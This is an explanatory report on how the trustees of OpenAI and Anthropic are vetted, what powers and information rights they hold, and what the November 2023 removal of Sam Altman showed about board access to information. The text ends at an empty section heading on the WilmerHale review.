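# Security vetting of the trustees and nonprofit directors who oversee AI companies

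## AI company trustees and US security clearances

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each given a small group with a public mission the power to choose and remove company directors. At OpenAI, the group is the board of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, it is a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This section calls the members of both groups "trustees". Security vetting is any check by a government, a company or a third party of how far to trust a person with sensitive information. The best-known form in the United States is the security clearance, a government decision that someone is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level.

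No known public rule requires these trustees to hold a security clearance, so someone who helps choose the board of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) may have passed no government security check. Requiring clearances may not solve this, because the US system ties them to specific government work and does not cover most of an AI company's own secrets.

### The two bodies

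OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices across both organisations. Most foundation directors also sit on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency. Paul Christiano, who joined later, researches how to make AI systems act as people intend and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates advanced models. When the foundation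 announced his appointment, it said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, but it did not say whether he holds a clearance.

Anthropic's trust has five seats. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it described the members as "financially disinterested" and gave them one-year terms; Christiano was among the first five. Anthropic has since said that sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares with no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, those shares generally let the trust elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who are to make up a majority of the board. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*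 that the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One seat was vacant.

Some of these people have worked close to government secrets, Nakasone in office and Stubbs as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology. Any clearance they hold probably comes from that work, not from their seats as trustees. Under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), essential officials who have been without a clearance for more than 24 months must fill in the forms again.

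### How a person gets a clearance

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for companies, universities and any other outside body to which the executive branch gives classified information. It defines a "contractor" as an organisation that the government has already found eligible for such access, and a personnel clearance as the equivalent finding about an individual.

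Before a contractor asks the government to clear anyone, it must determine that access to classified information is essential to that person's work on a classified contract. It must limit its requests to the minimum the work needs and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" for later use. It may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and the rules define a consultant as someone under contract whom the contractor pays directly for professional or technical help.

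An outside trustee of an AI company may not meet the first requirement for a contractor clearance. Nobody has publicly applied these rules to such trustees, but on a plain reading an outside trustee is neither an employee nor a consultant, and overseeing a company is not the same as working on a classified contract. A trustee might still gain access to classified information in two other ways. The first is through a separate test for "key management personnel", the officials whom a contractor must have cleared or formally excluded from classified information, which can cover people on or above a board. The second is through a federal agency, since any agency can give classified information under its control to an individual of its choosing, outside the contractor system. This second route is open to a trustee whose company has no classified contract, provided that an agency is willing to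 use it.

After a sponsor makes the request, the applicant completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about personal history, foreign contacts, finances and conduct, and supplies fingerprints and proof of citizenship. The contractor's security officer reviews the form only to check that it is adequate and complete, and may not share its contents within the company or use them for any other purpose. The company therefore learns very little about its trustees from the clearance process beyond the result.

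Government investigators then check the answers. One tier of investigation covers access up to the Secret level, and a more demanding tier covers Top Secret and "sensitive compartmented information", the category for intelligence sources and methods. Investigators use automated record checks wherever they can and interview people when they need to resolve a concern. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

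The cognizant security agency, the federal agency that oversees the contractor's handling of classified information, decides whether to grant a clearance. For most contractors this is the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. Its officials apply a common set of thirteen adjudicative guidelines, which cover concerns such as foreign influence, finances, drug use and outside activities. Access must be "clearly consistent" with national security interests, so an applicant has no presumption in their favour. During the full investigation, the agency can grant a US citizen temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year.

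A successful applicant must still sign a non-disclosure agreement with the US government, rather than the employer, in front of a witness. If the applicant refuses to sign, the contractor must deny access and report the refusal. Vetting continues for as long as the person remains eligible. Automated systems can check their records at any time, and the contractor must report adverse information about them.

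A person who meets all these conditions must also have a need-to-know before reading a particular document. Someone who lawfully holds the information must determine that the recipient requires it to perform tasks essential to a classified contract or programme. A trustee with a Top Secret clearance who wanted the details of a military project would need a defined role in the project or its governance that the holder accepted as a reason to share them, and a general wish to supervise the company well would not be enough.

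### How an organisation gets a clearance

Despite its name, a facility clearance is a decision about a legal entity, not a building. The government must separately approve the storage of classified material on the organisation's premises. Until the organisation has its facility clearance, neither it nor its employees may access classified information under the contractor rules, even if the employees have been cleared individually.

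An organisation cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and can do so only if the organisation needs access to classified information to take part in a contract or a bid. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the process for the Pentagon, warns newcomers that needing background checks for a job or for entry to a building does not meet this test. An AI company with no classified work for its trustees to oversee therefore could not obtain a facility clearance just to have them vetted as a precaution.

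If an organisation has a sponsor, officials check several things that a personnel investigation does not cover. The organisation must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that the agency finds inconsistent with the national interest. Its senior management official (usually the chief executive), security officer, insider threat official and any other key managers the agency picks must also go through the personnel process.

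Facility clearances and managers' personal clearances therefore depend on each other. The 2021 handbook gives a company 20 days from the agency's welcome email to submit its corporate documents and 45 days to submit its key managers' questionnaires, but the agency issues no final facility clearance until every essential manager is cleared at the same level. If a trustee were an essential manager, a slow investigation could delay the whole company's clearance. For some managers, the governing board can instead pass a formal resolution that bars them from classified information.

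### Three kinds of sensitive information

Discussions of trustees and "security" tend to run together three bodies of information with different gatekeepers. A clearance governs only the first.

Classified information is information the government has designated for protection under a presidential executive order or the Atomic Energy Act. Its three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a disclosure could do. In AI, the clearest example is what military users type into a model on a classified network, along with the model's replies. A less obvious case is "Restricted Data", which the rules define as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what officials have removed from the category. On its face, that definition could cover the results of a company's own test of whether a model can help design a nuclear bomb.

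Export controls can cover unclassified information, and their restrictions depend on nationality and destination. The leading example dates from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It also cited the doctrine of "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States as an export. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that access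 was back worldwide. The Commerce Department's letter, quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also withdrew the licence requirement for deemed exports.

The episode shows that this kind of control has little to do with vetting. Under the order, a US citizen who had never been investigated could keep using the models, but a foreign engineer who had helped build them could not.

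Company-sensitive information is everything else that an AI developer needs to keep secret, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), unrepaired security weaknesses, unpublished test results and unreleased capabilities. These are probably the secrets that matter most to a trustee's work, but the clearance system does not cover them. The government's main category for sensitive but unclassified material, "controlled unclassified information", also excludes information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. Access to company-sensitive information depends on company policy, contracts and the ordinary legal duties of directors and trustees. A trustee therefore needs no clearance to lawfully receive a briefing on how someone might steal a model's weights, and even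 the highest clearance would not entitle them to one.

The same item can fall under more than one heading. Fable 5's weights were a company secret throughout, and the model was also under export control for two weeks in June.

### What the two companies do for the government

OpenAI's national security work has grown quickly and now includes classified work. For unclassified work, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's internal AI platform, which serves three million military and civilian staff. It also mentioned earlier work with the military research agency DARPA on cyber defence and a pilot with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Approval took months of security testing, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported the tool's arrival on 31 August. Some of what outsiders know about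 the terms of this work comes from records The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the records show that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

A separate agreement covers the classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI described a deployment for classified use and promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers", with cleared safety and alignment researchers also involved. Some OpenAI staff therefore either hold personnel clearances or were to obtain them. The promise did not cover directors.

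Anthropic's position is harder to describe because the government has spent much of 2026 trying to stop using its products. In 2025, the company introduced models for agencies working in classified environments. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump announced that he was directing every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

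It is unclear how much classified work remains. In June, the department said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*), but it did not say how much of the remainder was classified. This matters for the trustees because a company that does not need classified access has no basis for a facility clearance, and without one its trustees cannot get personnel clearances through the company.

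No known public record shows that either company holds a facility clearance or requires its trustees to hold personnel clearances. The lack of a record is weak evidence that they do not, because the rules forbid contractors to use a facility clearance for advertising or promotion, so a cleared company has little reason to mention it. OpenAI has promised cleared engineers, so some part of it probably has a facility clearance or has sought one, since a contractor's employees cannot see classified information without it. However, an agency could also have granted the individuals access directly. The same inference is unsafe for Anthropic, because an agency or a cleared partner can run a developer's model on a classified network without the developer's own staff seeing what goes in. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust could also contain a condition about clearances, but *Anthropic's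 corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement is not public.

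## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's trustees can decide and are entitled to know

OpenAI's trustees have more direct power than Anthropic's, and most of them see more of the company's business. The OpenAI Foundation can replace any director of the company it controls, and one of its committees can stop a model's release. Anthropic's trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, advise its leaders and get advance notice of some major transactions, but they cannot themselves order the company to do anything. It is unclear how either group is paid.

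The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was private in early October but now appears to be public. Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits on 26 October, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share offering had closed, so the governance terms it proposed in October now apply.

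### Electing four of Anthropic's seven directors

The trust holds one share of Class T stock, which carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. It elects the Class T directors, who fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* tied each increase in the number of directors the trust could elect to dates and fundraising milestones. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026.

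The trust has not always used its right to a majority. In April, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to join its earlier choices, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May. In early October, loops noted that the trustees had yet to replace him, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, still reported one empty seat on 28 October. For about five months, the trust's choices made up only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter in force in early October, if those three had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

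Trustees elect new members by majority vote and can renew their own one-year terms without limit, according to Zinner. They must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice of an appointment. The notice lets the company raise concerns about a candidate, including security concerns, before that person takes the seat.

Anthropic's S-1 expressly rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Kahn reported that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks and its effects on society. They can also comment in public, as they do at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

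A trustee who thought a new model too dangerous to release could advise against it. If the company went ahead anyway, the trustees could replace directors and hope that the new board would act differently. Replacing directors would probably take longer than a release decision, so the power is better suited to changing a company's direction than to stopping a particular launch.

A Wall Street Journal article of 22 October, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), seems to give the trust more power than this, describing it as able to block important decisions. The two accounts are consistent if "block" means acting through the directors the trust elects. loops understands the trust's right to advance notice as serving that purpose.

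### How others can limit or override the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders cannot outvote the trust on the board seats it fills. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. If a majority of the founders still involved cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but Zinner notes that both hold non-voting shares.

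Employees have a narrower way to limit the trust, which applies to one of the four Class T seats, the "designated" seat. If the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网.

The designated director's seat could decide who controls the board, because the founders' share elects three directors and the trust freely fills three other seats. If the committee rejected the trust's choice and the employees agreed, the trust could lose its working majority. This is probably what Mowshowitz (2026) means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by writing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could not do this alone, because under the S-1 employees vote on certain limited matters through a special class of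 stock, Class E, which Anthropic bars the co-founders from holding.

The company's president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the committee that can start this process, which gives a manager a role in checking the trust. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors on its nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder or group can elect most of the board. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the trust's power over the board gives Anthropic this status, and that the company is using the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

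Stockholders may have a broader override. Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. loops found no such mechanism in September's version of the company charter, which required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of other shareholders, to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement.

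How easy an override would be depends on how the agreement counts votes. If the founders' 50.1% counts in full, they would already have much of the required vote. If the agreement counts votes by economic ownership, they would need the support of large investors such as Amazon and Google.

Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the Class T share disappeared or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

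### What Anthropic's trustees are entitled to know

The Anthropic trust's best-documented right is to receive advance notice. Before the share offering, the company's charter required Anthropic to tell the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This arrangement dates back to the trust's beginnings, when *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described advance notice of key actions.

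Being notified of a transaction doesn't give trustees a regular view of the company's work. A trustee could learn that Anthropic planned to transfer a powerful model without hearing that an earlier test had shown the model behaving dangerously. Trustees depend more on company policy for that kind of information. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, executives who decided to proceed with a new model first had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the report on the model's capabilities and the feedback they had received. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this duty may have changed. A company can usually rewrite its policies more easily than its charter.

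Delaware company law might give trustees another route to information, though no publicly known case has applied it to the trust. A director of a Delaware company can inspect its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. Stockholders have a narrower right. They must show a proper purpose, and since 2025 the law has mostly confined them to formal records such as board minutes and the papers sent to directors. The trust holds a share, so the trustees could probably use the stockholders' route. It would be slow, and more useful for finding out what went wrong than for following a decision as it happens.

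Trustees could also ask the directors they elected for information. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director it put on the board, if everyone understands that the director acts as the stockholder's representative. Class T directors probably do not fit this description. The trust chooses them to balance the public mission against other interests, not to take its instructions, and they owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders.

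Anthropic's trustees therefore probably know much less than the directors they choose, especially about safety. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. They are better placed than any trustee to see unreleased test results and security weaknesses.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control of its company

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. Unlike at Anthropic, where the founders elect a separate block of seats, no group of founders or investors elects its own block at OpenAI.

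Some of the foundation's powers also rest on promises to public officials. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have challenged the reorganisation of October 2025. Both agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted terms set out in memoranda that month. The terms confirm the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. They also require those directors to consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured advance notice of significant changes in governance.

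If OpenAI ignored the foundation's rights, an attorney general could use legal powers over charities to intervene, but would usually have to learn of the problem first and might choose not to act. Anthropic's trust agreement relies on private enforcement instead. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes lawyers who worked on the trust as saying that the company itself and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the agreement.

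Most foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they receive its papers, attend its meetings and have a director's right to inspect its records, without needing a special channel between the two organisations. The disadvantage is that when the foundation reviews a decision of the company's board, most of the foundation's directors will already have taken part in it.

### The Safety and Security Committee and its observers

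The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power that either group of trustees holds. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, it can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks before release or halt the release, even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own rules would allow the release.

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman among its members. That September it reorganised the committee without him, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Nakasone, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said at the time that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a launch until its concerns were addressed.

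It is unclear whether or how often the committee has used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays until the company had put certain protections in place. He would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The terms agreed with the attorneys general keep Kolter, as the committee's chair, off the company's board, so that at least one person reviewing safety has no duty to run the business. California's memorandum gives him "full observation rights" at board meetings and access to the information the board receives about AI safety. Paul Christiano also has an observer's seat.

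An observer attends meetings and receives papers but has no vote. This may help oversight, since Kolter and Christiano can hear what the company's directors hear without sharing responsibility for their decisions. It also means that someone who is neither an employee nor a director can see some of the company's most sensitive information. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have a similar role.

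The committee's power to halt a release also depends on what managers tell it. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives, but this may not help him if an important test result never reaches the board. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 complained of a similar problem.

### Trustees with government or security backgrounds

Each body includes two people with notable experience in government, national security or defence advice. Richard Fontaine, a member of Anthropic's trust, worked at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff before leading the Center for a New American Security. Chris Stubbs belongs to the JASON advisory group, and when he joined the trust in October, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his experience with government and the national laboratories, Kahn reported.

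Paul Nakasone of the OpenAI Foundation led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024. Probably few people now outside government have had wider access to classified information. Christiano left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the office he now advises. He has helped oversee both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has worked for the government body that evaluates their models.

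Trustees can also take jobs at the companies they oversee. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined its trust, whose members help choose the company's directors. Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in geopolitical competition. Cuéllar left about seven months later, in August, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, a role under the company's executives.

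No public evidence shows that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a rule against holding its shares does not remove that reason. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce the problem but might discourage some good candidates.

### Who is paid

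The available evidence does not show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's trustees are paid.

Anthropic says its trustees have no financial interest in the company. That rules out a stake in its profits but not a fixed fee for their time, and it is unclear whether they receive one. Rijo lists an exhibit on directors' pay, but Anthropic's directors and trustees are different people.

According to loops, Anthropic's trust does not have to publish its accounts or make any other public filings, so anything outsiders learn about trustees' pay will probably come from the company's own disclosures.

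OpenAI's payments to its directors should be easier to check. US tax law lets a charity pay its directors reasonable compensation, but the charity must report the amounts on Form 990, a public annual return. The return also covers pay from related organisations, which matters because most foundation directors have a second role at the company. OpenAI's return for 2023 listed Altman's pay as about $76,000, but he was an employee, so the figure is of little use in estimating what outside directors were paid. Before the reorganisation, OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity in the company. It is unclear what they receive now for either role.

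These details affect a trustee's independence. They also matter under the contractor rules, which define consultants partly by direct fees for professional advice, so a trustee whom the company pays that way could look more like a consultant.

### Doubts about the trustees' real power

Critics have doubted the power of Anthropic's trust almost since it began. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that it could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the relevant terms at the time.

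Later events have resolved part of this criticism. The trust can now elect four directors, a majority of the board, which the essay predicted only by 2027, and it has already elected several. The share offering gave the founders a majority of the general vote but preserved the trust's right to elect those directors. Anthropic has also filed the agreement whose disclosure the essay called for. However, the central doubt remains, because no known dispute has yet set the trustees against the founders or large investors. Electing directors whom everyone welcomes does little to show that the trustees could impose one whom the founders oppose.

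Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The present membership gives this some support. The four trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for AI safety research, although the prospectus lists that field first among the trust's intended areas of expertise. One could reply that the trustees' main task is to choose directors, which requires good judgement of people more than technical knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of their role in elections, but it is less convincing for their advisory role, which specifically concerns AI's risks.

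The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite strengths. Kolter and Christiano are both AI researchers, and the committee Kolter chairs has explicit power to halt a release. The Foundation's weakness is the overlap between the two boards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that had criticised OpenAI's reorganisation, told the Associated Press that the commitments to the attorneys general could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, but could also turn out to be only words on paper.

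Commercial pressure will test both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could actually say no when a company's financial interests conflict with its mission. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Such authority is more likely to survive if trustees can use it quickly and with good information. OpenAI's committee seems better placed than Anthropic's trust on both counts, provided that its members are willing to act against a company that most of them may also help to direct.

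### How the two bodies compare

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation board |
|---|---|---|
| Power over directors | Elects and removes four of seven; one of those seats has an extra check | Appoints and can replace all of them |
| Power over model releases | No direct power; trustees can advise or replace directors | The Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt a release |
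| Main limits on that power | Employees can decide a dispute over one seat; a supermajority of stockholders may be able to change the trust | Most foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Information rights | Advance notice of certain major actions; other access depends largely on company policy | Most members have full access as company directors; Kolter and Christiano attend as observers |
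| Outside enforcement | The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust | The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the terms |
| Pay | No financial stake in Anthropic; unclear whether trustees receive a fee | Altman is a company employee; outside directors' current pay is unclear |
| Distance from daily management | Far: trustees have no authority over management or strategy | Close for most: Altman runs the company and others serve on its board; the observers are further away |

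## What the November 2023 OpenAI crisis showed about board access to information

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was reinstated five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Former directors and executives have since said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, did not know that Altman owned an investment fund with OpenAI's name, and could not rely on what he said about safety reviews. Altman denies trying to deceive the board.

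None of the information the directors say they lacked is known to have been classified, so security clearances probably would not have given them access to it. Clearances might have helped with the separate question of whether foreign spies could steal OpenAI's secrets. The crisis is better evidence for requiring managers to keep directors informed than for having the government vet the directors.

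### Altman's removal and return

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, as the renamed foundation's board does now. The 2023 board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an Australian researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day in a short blog post. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

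That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, Anthropic's leaders joined a call about it but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed a merger but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

By Monday 20 November, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff to work under Altman, and within days more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).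 Altman returned on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

### The trial and its verdict

Most of the sworn evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

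On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on his accusations (The Decoder, 2026).

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. The status of any appeal is unclear.

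So no court has decided whether Altman misled his directors. Even a verdict on Musk's claims might not have settled that question, because they concerned the charity's purpose and assets, and the directors' complaints were only background.

Several of the witnesses also had reasons to favour one side. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Murati runs an OpenAI competitor, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the crisis. Sutskever also runs a rival company. But he testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so his criticism of Altman deserves some extra weight.

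### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". The experience led her to believe that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company. She had told the same story on a podcast two years earlier (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

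Zilis supported her on the main point, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis called this the first concern about Altman that she raised within OpenAI.

Taylor and Summers gave OpenAI's fullest reply in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

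The reply may explain why managers did not think the launch needed the board's attention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told her. A rule that managers must report every public release would have covered ChatGPT, while a rule limited to "important" launches might not have, because few people inside or outside OpenAI expected it to become so popular.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

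The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies with money from outside investors, including Microsoft, but for several years Altman legally owned and controlled it. Toner said in her 2024 podcast that he had not told the board about his ownership, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that the directors began asking about the fund after one of them overheard a conversation at a dinner party.

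Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he was its general partner, the role that controls a fund, only temporarily and for tax reasons, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports him saying that he stays out of decisions on deals between OpenAI and companies in which he has an interest. He gave up control of the fund in 2024.

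This answers the suspicion that Altman was secretly profiting from the fund. It is a weaker answer to Toner's complaint that the directors did not know about his role and so could not judge whether it created a conflict. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

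### Safety approvals

The best-documented safety dispute is about something Altman allegedly told Murati, not the board. In 2023, OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided one model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati answered "No" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth.

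The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Murati said she made sure it went through the review. At trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on that assumption, and Murati's testimony contradicts an important part of it. Her account still suggests that an executive had to check for herself whether the chief executive was right about a safety rule.

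Evidence that Altman misinformed the directors themselves is less detailed and mostly unsworn. Toner said in the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Hagey described a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman said the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that the outside directors learned of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

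McCauley, who gave the broadest sworn account, described "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman denied being dishonest. He agreed that there had been "a breakdown of trust" between him and the board, but described it as a big difference of opinion.

### The WilmerHale review

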